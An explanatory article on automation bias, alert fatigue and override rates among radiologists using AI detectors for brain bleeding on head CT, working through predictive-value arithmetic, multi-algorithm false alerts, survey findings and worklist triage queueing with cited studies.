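# Automation bias and alert fatigue in radiology AI: how workflow placement and alert volume affect overrides and accuracy

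## What automation bias, alert fatigue and override rates mean in radiology

Radiologists are physicians who interpret X-rays, computed tomography (CT) scans and other medical images and write reports that other doctors act on. Radiology AI is software, now mostly built on neural networks, that analyses the same images for signs of disease. According to Knowable Magazine, the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared roughly 1,400 AI-enabled medical devices by early 2026, about three-quarters of them for radiology. A radiologist usually still decides what goes into the report, so the software's benefit to patients depends on whether the radiologist accepts its output when it is right and rejects it when it is wrong.

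Radiologists who use AI can make mistakes by trusting it too much or by ignoring it. Automation bias means following an automated output, or relying on the absence of one, when the radiologist's own check would have revealed the error. Alert fatigue means responding less strongly or more slowly to alerts after seeing many of them, especially many false ones. A hospital might look for either problem in its override rate, which is the share of AI outputs of one kind (positive or negative) that radiologists contradict in their signed reports. Agreement between the report and the AI is called concordance. Overrides and concordance are easy to count, but they don't show whether the radiologist or the AI was correct.

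### One head CT, from scanner to review

A patient on blood thinners arrives at an emergency department after a fall, and the physician orders a head CT to look for bleeding inside the skull. A technologist runs the scan, and the scanner sends the images to the hospital's archive. The scan joins the worklist, the queue from which radiologists take their next case. A radiologist opens it, scrolls through the slices, compares them with any earlier scan and dictates a report, then corrects and signs it. The emergency physician acts on the report. Weeks later, a colleague may reread the scan for a quality review.

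AI can be used before, during or after the radiologist's read. In triage, software analyses images as they reach the archive. If it detects suspected bleeding, it issues an alert and moves the scan up the queue; some triage designs also remove normal-looking scans from human reading altogether. In concurrent support, the radiologist sees the AI output while interpreting the scan, often as a prompt, meaning a mark or score on a region of the image. In post-read quality assurance, the software compares its own result with the finished report and flags disagreements. The review *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026) describes a version in which language-processing software checks the transcribed report against the image findings and issues an alert only where the two differ.

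These boundaries are less clear in practice, because a triage alert on the worklist appears before the radiologist sees the first image and can influence the read as well as the order of the queue. The same review describes this as a problem for trainees, who lose the chance to look at the scan without a hint. Post-read alerts appear only when the AI's result differs from the radiologist's report, so each one starts as an override, and the radiologist then decides whether to amend the report.

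### How good the software is, and how good it seems

Sensitivity is the share of scans with bleeding that the software flags. Specificity is the share of scans without bleeding that it leaves unflagged. Prevalence is the share of all scans in which bleeding is present. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of alerts that are true:

PPV = true alerts ÷ (true alerts + false alerts)

PPV depends on prevalence as well as on the software. When few patients are bleeding, even a detector with high sensitivity and specificity can produce more false alerts than true ones, because each of the many scans without bleeding could trigger a false alert.

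Radiologists get to know an AI tool's PPV by using it. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014) argue in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* that people who work with an alarm system can learn its predictive value more or less accurately from experience, but not its underlying technical properties. The same reasoning applies to the negative predictive value, the share of unflagged scans that are truly free of the disease. That share tends to rise as the disease gets rarer. The absence of a flag for a rare condition is therefore nearly always correct, and a radiologist who relies on it will seldom find that it was wrong.

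### Cockpits and alarm panels

The study of automation bias began in aviation. In the 1990s, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues put pilots of highly automated aircraft through flight scenarios in which they could make automation-related errors. Their paper, *Automation bias*, defined the bias as the use of automated cues "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". It produces two kinds of error. In radiology, an omission error is missing a finding because the AI did not flag it, and a commission error is accepting a false finding because the AI flagged it.

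In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka measured both kinds in a simpler setting. Eighty undergraduates each flew eight simulated flights, tracking a target with a joystick while they watched gauges and a map. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. Of 100 events, the aid was right on 88, failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on six. Skitka had told the participants that the aid could fail and that their instruments were always correct.

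Participants with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events that it failed to announce, against 0.18 for those without it. They also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, and 23% followed all six. The aided group still did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses in 100 against 83.68, because it gained more on the 88 events that the aid got right than it lost on the other twelve. The new errors would not have been visible from the total score alone. Participants followed the aid's recommendations even though they underestimated it, guessing on a questionnaire that it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%.

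Later researchers linked automation bias to attention. Parasuraman and Riley classed overreliance on automation as misuse, which can lead to monitoring failures or biased decisions. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, found that people become complacent, monitoring the automation less closely, when manual tasks compete with the automated one for their attention. A radiologist who reads scans while answering calls from the emergency department works under roughly those conditions.

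The idea of alert fatigue comes from research on alarms, where its older name is the cry-wolf effect. People who have met many false alarms respond slowly to the next one or ignore it. Manzey and colleagues ran four laboratory experiments in which a total of 256 participants did a quality-control task with the help of an alarm while also working on other tasks. The researchers varied the PPV, the share of alarms that were true, from 0.1 to 0.9. When half or fewer of the alarms were true and participants could not check them, most participants left a substantial number unanswered. Manzey and colleagues also describe probability matching, a habit seen in earlier studies, in which people told that 80% of alarms are true respond to about 80% of them. If they can't tell true alarms from false ones, people who do this are right only 68% of the time, compared with 80% if they respond to every alarm.

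Giving laboratory participants access to data on whether an alarm was valid dramatically reduced the cry-wolf effect, whether the check took much effort or little, though extra workload from other tasks altered the result. This is partly good news for radiology, because radiologists always have the images to check against. But while the participants could look up evidence about an alarm, a radiologist who checks a faint grey patch on a head CT has to interpret it, and may end up as uncertain as before.

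Alarm researchers also distinguish two responses that people commonly call "trusting the AI." Meyer (2001), in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, called them compliance, which is acting when the alarm sounds, and reliance, which is refraining from action while it is silent. With the head CT, a radiologist complies by reporting the bleed that the software flagged, and relies by searching an unflagged scan less carefully. In theory, false alarms should reduce compliance and missed events should reduce reliance. The evidence that Manzey and colleagues review is mixed, and in some experiments false alarms reduced both.

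The absence of an alert has received less attention than alerts themselves. *MDEF-AI*, a 2026 framework for evaluating clinical AI, proposes the term "AI omission trust" for the tendency to treat a missing alert as positive evidence that the patient is safe, regardless of how often the software misses disease. The inference is partly sound, because a negative result from a sensitive detector does make bleeding less likely. It becomes a problem when the radiologist relies on that result instead of searching the images. According to the paper, the danger grows with the software's reputation, because clinicians who trust the software more are more reassured when it gives no alert.

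Radiologists can also make the opposite error, automation neglect, which means giving AI output less weight than its accuracy warrants. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), a paper on how people revise their beliefs after AI advice, summarises an experiment by the economist Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues in which radiologists underweighted AI predictions. They also ignored the statistical dependence between those predictions and their own information. Much of what the software detects is in the same images the radiologist has examined, so its agreement is weaker confirmation than a separate opinion would be.

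### Four cases and one override rate

An AI output is right or wrong, and the radiologist follows or overrides it. In each of these four cases, the output may be an alert or the absence of one.

| | Radiologist follows the AI | Radiologist overrides the AI |
|---|---|---|
| **AI is right** | Correct report | Error: rejects a true alert, or reports a finding on a scan that the AI correctly left unflagged |
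| **AI is wrong** | Error: accepts a false alert, or misses a finding that the AI did not flag | Correct report |

Each column contains both a correct report and an error. The override rate is the total of the right-hand column, so it doesn't distinguish good judgement from bad. Concordance, the total of the left-hand column, has the same limitation.

Suppose the software issues 100 alerts for bleeding, one per patient, and 84 are true and 16 false, a PPV of 84%. A perfect reader rejects the 16 false alerts and accepts the rest, for an override rate of 16%. A reader who rejects eight false alerts and eight true ones has the same override rate, but misses eight patients with bleeding and accepts eight false findings. The table also shows a reader who overrides 16 alerts at random, as a probability matcher would, and one who accepts everything.

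| Reader | Alerts overridden | True alerts rejected | False alerts accepted | Wrong reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rejects 8 false and 8 true | 16 | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| Overrides 16 at random (average) | 16 | 13.4 | 13.4 | 26.9 |
| Accepts every alert | 0 | 0 | 16 | 16 |

Three readers with the same override rate file between zero and about 27 wrong reports. The reader who splits overrides evenly between true and false alerts is wrong as often as a colleague who accepts every alert without opening the images. That reader arguably does more harm, because missing a bleed is usually worse than reporting one that isn't there.

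A line of algebra shows where the information goes missing. Let *w* be the number of false alerts, *k* the number of overrides and *t* the number of true alerts among those overrides. The reader has then rejected *k* − *t* false alerts and accepted the remaining *w* − *k* + *t*. Adding the *t* true alerts wrongly rejected gives

wrong reports = *w* − *k* + 2*t*

With 16 false alerts and 16 overrides this comes to 2*t*, and the override rate contains nothing about *t*.

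Override rates are somewhat informative at the extremes. Nina Kottler, chief medical AI officer of Mosaic Clinical Technologies, told Knowable Magazine that if radiologists accept the AI result 99 times in 100 when it is known to be only 95% accurate, her team talks to them. With five wrong outputs and one override, they would have accepted at least four errors. But a radiologist who overrode five of the 100 would pass the same test even if the AI had been right all five times. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, suggests override rates as a possible safety indicator but says the idea still needs prospective validation. Changes in the rate over time are also hard to interpret. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) takes up the case of radiologists who use AI to look for pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lungs). If they override it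 less often over time, they may have learned when the software is right, or they may have stopped checking.

Researchers met this problem earlier in electronic prescribing, where software warns doctors about risky drug orders. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed how often alerts were overridden separately from whether the overrides were appropriate. Prescribers can override alerts often and still be right in most cases. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, a study of drug-interaction alerts in US primary care from 2009 to 2011, assessed eight overrides from each of the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates. Of these 496 overrides, 338 (68.2%) were appropriate, but the rest included drug combinations that put patients at risk of heart damage or a sharp fall in blood pressure.

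Following an alert does not prove that the alert was relevant. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* reviewed records of 382 medication alerts from 2019 and 2020, of which physicians had overridden 200 and let 182 stand. Only 28 of the 382 were clinically relevant. Even if physicians overrode none of those 28, 154 of the 182 alerts they let stand were irrelevant. The researchers picked drugs whose alerts physicians often overrode, so the figure applies to a poor set of alerts and not the whole system.

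A study needs an independent reference standard to distinguish the perfect reader from the reader who rejects eight true alerts. This standard must establish whether the patient was bleeding without relying on the AI output or the signed report. For a head CT, it could be a panel of neuroradiologists who read the scan without seeing either, supported by follow-up scans or findings at surgery. If a hospital instead treats the signed report as the truth, every overridden alert counts as false by definition, and both readers appear perfect.

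The study must also split its results by whether the AI was right, as the mammography experiments with deliberately wrong advice do. In the 100-alert example, this split shows the difference between the two readers. The perfect reader accepts all 84 true alerts and none of the 16 false ones, while the other accepts 76 true alerts and eight false ones. The study must split the results for scans without an alert in the same way. If the panel rereads only the cases in which the radiologist and the AI disagreed, it won't find the bleeds that both missed, which is where omission errors occur.

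Even a complete split doesn't show whether automation bias caused a miss, because a radiologist who misses an unflagged bleed might have missed it without any software. To establish that, a study has to measure how radiologists perform on the same scans unaided. In Skitka's flight simulator study, the aided group missed an average of 2.44 events. This could have been mistaken for ordinary inattention without the control group, which missed an average of 0.18.

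## How prevalence and specificity set the number of false alerts

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs a national teleradiology programme, in which radiologists read scans remotely. *Deep Learning to Detect Intracranial Hemorrhage in a National Teleradiology Program* (2024) evaluates an AI tool for detecting bleeding inside the skull, CINA v1.0 by Avicenna.ai, on 61,704 consecutive head CTs from the programme. Radiologists could see the tool's output while they read. A summary of the data, *VA National Teleradiology Program Noncontrast Head CT for AI ICH Evaluation (2021–2024)* (Del Gaizo, Osborne and colleagues, 2024), lists 3,383 scans on which the tool returned an error, which leaves 58,321 with a result.

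| | Radiologist reported bleeding | Radiologist reported no bleeding | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alert** | 1,192 | 4,464 | 5,656 |
| **No alert** | 384 | 52,281 | 52,665 |
| **Total** | 1,576 | 56,745 | 58,321 |

The software flagged 1,192 of the 1,576 scans with reported bleeding, a sensitivity of 75.6%. It left 52,281 of the other 56,745 scans unflagged, a specificity of 92.1%. But only 1,192 of its 5,656 alerts matched a reported bleed, so its PPV was 21.1%.

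Its overall accuracy of 91.7% does not show this. Software that never issued an alert would have been right on 97.3% of the same scans, because 97.3% had no reported bleeding. Klontzas, Groot Lipman and colleagues (2025) therefore warn against relying on accuracy when a disease is rare, in *ESR Essentials*, recommendations from the European Society of Medical Imaging Informatics.

In this table, a false alert is one that the radiologist's report contradicted. The evaluation used that report as its reference standard, and radiologists wrote it with the AI output available. The 4,464 false alerts are therefore overrides. Radiologists overrode the AI on 79% of scans with an alert and 0.7% of scans without one. Two senior radiologists cross-referenced the AI outputs, according to *Systematic review of commercial artificial intelligence tools* (2025), and the known causes of false alerts included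 calcifications, image artefacts and changes after surgery. Still, if 1% of the overridden alerts had marked a real bleed, about 45 scans with bleeding would be wrongly counted as false alerts.

### Where the 21% comes from

Let *p* be the prevalence, *Se* the sensitivity and *Sp* the specificity. Among *N* scans, *pN* show bleeding, and the software flags *Se* × *pN* of them. The other (1 − *p*)*N* scans show none, and it flags a fraction 1 − *Sp* of those. Dividing the true alerts by all alerts cancels *N*:

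PPV = *Se* × *p* ÷ [*Se* × *p* + (1 − *Sp*) × (1 − *p*)]

At the VA's prevalence of 2.7%, 1,000 scans include 27 with bleeding. The software flags about 20 of these and misses seven. It also flags 77 of the 973 scans without bleeding, so 77 of the 97 alerts radiologists see are false. If true and false alerts arrive in random order, there is about a 30% chance that the next five alerts will all be false.

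Writing the same formula in odds separates the software from the patients:

true alerts ÷ false alerts = [*Se* ÷ (1 − *Sp*)] × [*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)]

The first bracket describes the software and is about 9.6 here, so a scan with bleeding is 9.6 times as likely to trigger an alert as a scan without it. The second is the odds of bleeding before anyone has looked at the scan, about 1 to 36. Multiplying them gives one true alert for every 3.7 false ones. An alert from this tool is real evidence of bleeding because it raises the probability from 2.7% to 21%, but bleeding is rare enough in these scans that a patient with an alert probably isn't bleeding.

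The next table changes one quantity at a time. All counts are per 1,000 scans, and I­CT volume stays the same.

| Setting | True alerts | False alerts | All alerts | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VA figures | 20 | 77 | 97 | 21% |
| Prevalence raised to 15% | 113 | 67 | 181 | 63% |
| Specificity raised to 98% | 20 | 19 | 40 | 51% |
| Sensitivity raised to 100% | 27 | 77 | 104 | 26% |

Small differences in the totals are due to rounding. A hospital with a prevalence of 15% would have a much higher PPV than the VA because it would have far more true alerts, but its radiologists would see nearly as many false alerts, 67 instead of 77. Higher specificity reduces the number of false alerts. Perfect sensitivity would hardly change the VA's PPV, because it would add at most seven true alerts. To reach a PPV of 90% at the VA's prevalence and sensitivity, the tool would need a specificity of about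 99.8%.

### The same tools in other hospitals

Other studies fit this pattern. In *Performance of AI vs radiology residents in the detection of intracranial hemorrhage* (2026), software with a specificity of 94.4% had a PPV of 73.2% on 2,153 scans, which implies a prevalence of about 15%. In *Revolutionizing Intracranial Hemorrhage Diagnosis* (2024), where 9.2% of scans showed bleeding, Viz.ai ICH had a specificity of 98.3% and a PPV of 81.3%. With the same sensitivity and specificity, Viz.ai ICH would have a PPV of about 58% at the VA's prevalence.

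CINA v1.0 had a much higher PPV in an earlier test. *Validation of a Deep Learning Tool in the Detection of Intracranial Hemorrhage*, published in 2021, compared it with the consensus of two neuroradiologists on 814 scans, of which 255 (31%) showed bleeding. It issued 233 true alerts and 14 false ones, a PPV of 94%. With the same sensitivity (91.4%) and specificity (97.5%), its PPV at the lower prevalence in the VA would have been about 50%. The further drop to 21% came mainly from lower specificity and partly from lower sensitivity, although the two studies also used different reference standards.

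Such gaps are easy to overlook because, as Klontzas and colleagues explain, studies submitted for regulatory approval commonly use a set of scans in which about half show disease, which keeps the required sample small. Their example is a cleared tool for incidental pulmonary embolism with a sensitivity of 94% and a specificity of 95%. Its PPV would be 95% at a prevalence of 50%, but only 37% at a prevalence of 3%, so most alerts would be false.

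A stricter threshold can raise a detector's specificity, but the detector then misses more disease. *Systematic Review of Artificial Intelligence for Abnormality Detection in High-volume Neuroimaging* (2023) lists one bleeding detector whose prevalence-adjusted PPV rose from 26.6% to 46.5% at its stricter setting, while its sensitivity fell from 94.6% to 82.0%.

### Several algorithms on one scan

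Hospitals can run more than one algorithm on a scan, for example to look for bleeding, a skull fracture and early signs of stroke on the same head CT. Suppose the patient has none of these. Each algorithm correctly stays silent with a probability equal to its specificity. If their errors are independent, the probability that all of them stay silent is the product of the specificities, and so

chance of at least one false alert = 1 − (*Sp*₁ × *Sp*₂ × … × *Sp*ₙ)

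The table shows this chance for algorithms of equal specificity. The middle column uses 95.1%, the pooled specificity of commercial bleeding detectors in a meta-analysis by Alhasan, Azzam and colleagues (2025), *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection*.

| Algorithms on the scan | Specificity 92.1% | Specificity 95.1% | Specificity 98% |
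|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.9% | 4.9% | 2.0% |
| 3 | 21.9% | 14.0% | 5.9% |
| 5 | 33.7% | 22.2% | 9.6% |
| 10 | 56.1% | 39.5% | 18.3% |

Ten algorithms that each look quite specific would thus put a false alert on roughly four in ten disease-free scans.

Independence is a strong assumption, because a patient who moves in the scanner may cause several algorithms to fail together. Shared failures change how the false alerts are spread over scans, but not their total. Five algorithms with 95.1% specificity will produce about 245 false alerts per 1,000 disease-free scans. If their errors are independent, those alerts fall on 222 scans. If all five always fail together, the alerts fall on 49 scans, with five on each.

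*Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms* (2026) compared three bleeding detectors and two radiologists on the same 3,902 emergency scans. At least one of the five gave a false positive on 209 scans, or 5.6% of all scans without bleeding. If the three algorithms' errors were independent, each would need a specificity of about 98% to keep their combined false-positive rate within 5.6%. Either these three were more specific than the pooled estimate, or their errors overlapped. Overlap is plausible for tools that look for the same disease and may be smaller for tools that look for different ones.

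The paper also describes many of the false alerts as easy for a human reader to dismiss, so the burden of an extra algorithm depends on how convincing its mistakes are as well as how many it makes. At least one algorithm also detected eight bleeds that both radiologists had missed.

### From many alerts to a weaker response

A false alert can take up time even when the radiologist correctly rejects it. At the VA, radiologists spent an average of 9 minutes 40 seconds on scans with a false alert and 8 minutes 38 seconds on scans where they and the software both found no bleeding. Over 4,464 false alerts, that difference adds up to about 77 hours. The alerts may not have caused all of it, because the calcifications and artefacts that trigger false alerts can also slow down a radiologist. The tool didn't make up for this by saving time on scans without an alert, since radiologists had averaged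 8 minutes 25 seconds on scans without bleeding before it was introduced. False alerts can also disturb the order of a worklist, and several prompts on one scan give the radiologist more to check.

False alerts may also cause alert fatigue. One cause of this fatigue is the learned distrust behind the cry-wolf effect, and some of that distrust is justified when the PPV is 21%. Even without distrust, a heavy workload could leave radiologists too little time or attention to sort true alerts from false ones. Repetition could also make them stop noticing familiar alerts.

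Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) compared explanations like these in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, using electronic health record data on 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York from 2010 to mid-2013. The clinicians received about 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and 326,000 alerts about drug interactions and allergies.

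With each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any given reminder. This is a relative change, so a clinician who started at 20% acceptance would drop to 14% with one more reminder and about 10% with two. Acceptance also fell by 10%, in relative terms, for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year.

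Seeing more patients made no measurable difference, and clinicians generally did not tire of new reminders over time. Ancker and colleagues could follow six reminders from their launch, and only one showed an early peak and then a decline. That reminder was for flu vaccination, and many patients had probably been vaccinated elsewhere by late in the season.

These results point to clutter and uninformative alerts more than to long exposure. But they compare different clinicians, and those who received more reminders may have had sicker patients or differed in other ways. One result also ran the opposite way, as clinicians who received more drug alerts per visit accepted more reminders. The earlier studies that Ancker and colleagues cite also had conflicting results. One influential review found no relationship between alert volume and the share of alerts overridden, while in another study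 the response rate to alerts about clinical trials fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

### What drug alerts can and cannot tell radiologists

Prescribers override most drug alerts. Across the 23 studies Poly and colleagues reviewed, average override rates ranged from 46.2% to 96.2%, and reviewers judged between 29.4% and 100% of the overrides appropriate. Prescribers often override even severe warnings. In *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* (2022), prescribers at a large teaching hospital overrode 88.2% of 38,409 alerts about very severe interactions. Pharmacists who reviewed overrides recommended a change in only 3.2% of cases, which suggests that many of the alerts were of little use.

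A high override rate is weak evidence of alert fatigue. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) examined 2,361 alerts about common painkillers for patients whose genes slow the breakdown of these drugs. Prescribers overrode between 34% and 40% of the alerts each year from 2020 to 2024, with no upward trend. They overrode 60% when the patient had taken such a drug before and about 4% when the patient had not. Such a large difference would be unlikely if prescribers had stopped reading the alerts.

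The form of the alert also matters. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (2026) reports that mandatory alerts in a prescription-checking system intercepted 96.9% of the prescriptions they concerned, while warnings intercepted 54.2% and reminders 0.99%. The three levels covered different kinds of problems, so the form of the alert can't explain the whole gap.

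There is less evidence for a direct effect of alert volume. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (2026) summarises a UK study in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift overrode more of them and reported a greater loss of vigilance than nurses who received fewer than ten. According to the review, the study's cross-sectional design and reliance on self-report limit any causal conclusion. Hospital ward monitors are a closer match to AI that makes frequent detection errors. The scoping review *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* (2026) included 48 studies of their alerts. Thirty found mainly negative effects, and staff in some hospitals ignored alarms or switched them off.

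Some of this probably happens in radiology too. Radiologists also learn how often an alert matters, and several alerts on one scan divide their attention much as several reminders in one visit divide a clinician's. Alerts could also repeat, when a calcification that triggered the software on one scan triggers it again on the next.

The size of these effects may not carry over to imaging, and applying the 30% drop per extra reminder to AI alerts would be guesswork. A drug alert is often correct that two drugs interact, and the prescriber decides whether the interaction matters for the patient, whereas a false imaging alert is wrong about what the scan shows. A prescriber can also close an alert without looking into it, but a radiologist has to read the scan anyway. The VA's 79% override rate would be unremarkable for drug alerts, yet its radiologists spent about a minute longer on the falsely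 flagged scans. They therefore don't seem to have dismissed the alerts wholesale, although a 14-month average could hide a gradual decline in attention.

### What the VA's radiologists thought of the tool

*Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* (Del Gaizo, 2026) surveyed radiologists in the same network about the same tool. Sixty-five replied, including 23 neuroradiologists. The table shows the share who agreed or strongly agreed with selected statements, with 95% confidence intervals.

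| Statement (paraphrased) | Agreed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| False alerts are rare enough to be acceptable | 18.5% | 10.9–29.6% |
| The AI correctly identifies most bleeds | 32.3% | 22.2–44.4% |
| I trust the AI when it agrees with me | 50.8% | 38.9–62.5% |
| I trust the AI when it conflicts with my first impression | 3.1% | 0.8–10.5% |
| Frequent false alerts make me second-guess my decisions | 30.8% | 20.9–42.8% |
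| I scrutinise a scan less after a negative AI result | 6.2% | 2.4–14.8% |
| Time spent on false alerts outweighs the benefits | 33.8% | 23.5–46.0% |

Fewer than a third of the surveyed radiologists agreed that the tool identified most bleeds, although it had flagged 75.6% of the reported ones. The survey paper borrows the term "accuracy paradox" from Scaringi and colleagues to describe a system that performs acceptably on technical measures but seems inaccurate to its users because so many of its alerts are false. The radiologists seem to have judged the tool's ability to find bleeds partly by its false alerts, which don't show how many bleeds it finds.

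The 3.1% figure may be close to appropriate for this tool, even though it looks like automation neglect. An alert that contradicts a competent radiologist is less likely to be true than an average alert. If a radiologist finds 95% of bleeds and makes errors independently of the software, then at the VA's prevalence, just over 1% of the alerts on scans the radiologist considers clear would be true. Trusting such an alert would usually be a mistake, but checking it may still be worthwhile because a missed bleed can be very serious.

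Few of the radiologists said they trusted the AI when they disagreed with it, but ten times as many said that false alerts made them doubt their own decisions. Almost a third (32.3%) felt legally vulnerable when overriding the AI. In the free-text comments, 22 respondents complained about false alerts and seven about results that arrived late or not at all.

These results are self-reported and come from an anonymous survey with an unvalidated questionnaire. Radiologists with strong opinions may have been more likely to reply, and respondents may have underreported careless reading. The percentages also combine "neutral" answers with disagreement, so the 81.5% who did not call false alerts acceptably rare include some who were neutral. A larger share of neuroradiologists than other radiologists said that the time lost to false alerts outweighed the tool's value (52.2% against 23.8%), but the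 groups were small, and the survey's other differences between them were no longer significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

The survey answers about negative results are the hardest to interpret because radiologists may search unflagged scans less carefully without realizing it. Radiologists reported bleeds on only 0.7% of the VA's unflagged scans, but these 384 bleeds made up almost a quarter of the 1,576 reported. Neither the survey nor the evaluation can show how many others they missed.

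## Triage: AI that acts before the scan is read

Triage software can issue an alert without changing the scan's place in the queue, or it can move the scan up. In a design known as rule-out, it removes low-risk scans from the worklist, and those patients get a normal result without a human reading the scan.

After an alert or a change in the queue, a radiologist still reads the scan and can override the software. When the software is used for rule-out, nobody reads the scans it clears, so the override rate for those scans is zero however much disease the software misses. Moving some scans up the queue makes the others wait longer, including any with a bleed that the software didn't detect.

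### How moving scans up changes the wait

Suppose one radiologist reads scans that arrive at random, and reading takes up 90% of the available time. This share is the utilisation. Let *R* be the average time left on the current read when a new scan arrives, counting zero if the radiologist is free. In first-come order, the new scan waits for the current read to finish and then for every scan already in the queue. The number of scans in the queue is the arrival rate times the average wait *W*, so reading them takes 0.9*W*. That gives

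*W* = *R* + 0.9*W*, so *W* = 10*R*

Now suppose that software flags a fraction *f* of the scans. The radiologist finishes the current scan, then reads flagged scans before unflagged ones. A flagged scan waits only for the current read and for other flagged scans ahead of it:

flagged wait = *R* ÷ (1 − 0.9*f*)

An unflagged scan waits for everything already in the queue, and also for any flagged scans that arrive in the meantime:

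unflagged wait = *R* ÷ [(1 − 0.9*f*) × (1 − 0.9)]

The table gives illustrative results, not measurements from a hospital. The values in minutes are based on read times that average 10 minutes and follow an exponential distribution (many short reads and a few very long ones), which makes *R* nine minutes.

| Share of scans flagged | Flagged scans wait | Unflagged scans wait | Average over all scans |
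|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 10*R* (90 min) | 10*R* (90 min) |
| 10% | 1.1*R* (10 min) | 11*R* (99 min) | 10*R* (90 min) |
| 40% | 1.6*R* (14 min) | 15.6*R* (141 min) | 10*R* (90 min) |

Reordering the queue doesn't change the average wait, because it gives the radiologist no extra reading time. The time saved on flagged scans is added to the wait for unflagged ones.

A bleed that the software misses waits with the unflagged scans. If the software flags 10% of scans, the missed bleed waits nine minutes longer than it would have without triage. At 40%, it waits 51 minutes longer. Thompson, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms*, a queueing study from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), combine detected and missed cases in one formula:

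average wait with disease = *Se* × flagged wait + (1 − *Se*) × unflagged wait

In the illustrative queue, the VA's detector, which has a sensitivity of 75.6% and flags about 10% of scans, would cut the average wait for a bleed from 90 minutes to about 32. The quarter of bleeds it missed would account for about three-quarters of the remaining waiting time. If the hospital then added algorithms for other diseases until 40% of scans were flagged, the average wait for a bleed would rise to about 45 minutes, even though the software detected as many bleeds as before.

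Unlike this model, the FDA model lets a flagged scan interrupt the current read. Some radiologists would rather finish the scan they are on, but many triage devices are designed on the assumption that they will switch at once. In one setting, 10% of scans show disease, the software has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 88%, and one radiologist takes an average of 10 minutes per scan. At 80% utilisation, triage saves the average diseased patient about 36 minutes of a 40-minute wait. (The paper also mentions a saving of "about an hour", which would be longer than the wait.) By the same formulas, the 5% of diseased patients whom the software misses wait almost 50 minutes. At 30% utilisation, triage saves only a few minutes because the queue is short.

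In the model, a more sensitive threshold can also be counterproductive. As the software flags more scans, patients with disease at first save more time, because most of the new flags are true. Then false alerts fill the front of the queue. If the software flags everything, the queue returns to first-come order and nobody saves any time.

Sorting unflagged scans to the end of the worklist is even riskier when new scans keep arriving. Baltruschat, Steinmeister and colleagues (2020), in *Smart chest X-ray worklist prioritization using artificial intelligence*, simulated a university hospital's chest X-ray queue and described the resulting delay for critical findings the AI missed as dangerously long. They also tested a way to counteract this delay. One simple remedy would be a maximum wait, after which any scan moves to the front, flagged or not.

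### Alerts for brain haemorrhage in practice

An alert that leaves the worklist order unchanged saves time only if the radiologist opens that scan early. A radiologist who ignores the alert may still find the bleed when the scan's turn comes, so alert fatigue could delay the diagnosis without causing a wrong report. Software that reorders the worklist doesn't depend on the radiologist noticing an alert, as long as the radiologist reads from the top.

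O'Neill, Xi and colleagues (2020), in *Active Reprioritization of the Reading Worklist Using Artificial Intelligence*, compared these approaches for bleeding on head CTs. They first sent notifications through a widget, a small window on the radiologist's screen, then flagged the scans on the worklist, and finally moved the flagged scans up. Their main outcome was the time between a scan's appearance on the worklist and the start of the read, adjusted for queue length. According to a record of the commentary *Should Artificial Intelligence Tell Radiologists Which Study to Read Next?*, neither the widget nor the flag measurably changed this wait or the turnaround time compared with historical controls. Once the software reordered the queue, scans with an alert waited an average of 12.02 minutes, compared with 15.45 minutes for scans without one.

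The 3.4-minute difference is between scans with and without an alert in the same reordered queue, not between waits before and after the AI was introduced. Moving one scan up delays others, so part of the difference could come from longer waits for scans without an alert. The faster group includes false alerts and the slower group includes missed bleeds, so the difference also isn't between patients with and without bleeding.

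An earlier deployment had a far larger gap. Arbabshirani, Fornwalt and colleagues (2018), in *Advanced machine learning in action*, trained a detector on 37,074 head CTs from the Geisinger health system in the US, then used it for three months to upgrade "routine" scans with suspected bleeding to "stat", the urgent category. The median time to detection was 19 minutes instead of 512, a result the review *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow* (2026) still cites. This again compares upgraded scans with scans that stayed routine, but the routine scans waited more than eight hours, so an upgrade could save hours. In O'Neill and colleagues' department, scans without an alert waited about 15 minutes, so no triage system could have saved much more than that on an average scan. Even there, routine scans gained the most. Waiting made up over 90% of their turnaround time, against just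 over 60% for the most urgent scans, Health Imaging reported.

At a university hospital in Basel, the software opened a pop-up on the radiologist's workstation but didn't reorder the worklist. *Utilization of Artificial Intelligence–based Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection on Emergent Noncontrast CT Images* (Seyam, Weikert and colleagues, 2022) covered 4,450 emergency patients, 3,017 of them after the tool's introduction. Before the tool, radiologists told the emergency department about a bleed an average of 70 minutes after the CT, usually by phone before writing the report. With the tool, the average was 63 minutes, and the confidence intervals overlapped (54–85 and 55–71). The time until emergency physicians requested specialist consultations barely changed, from 166 to 163 minutes.

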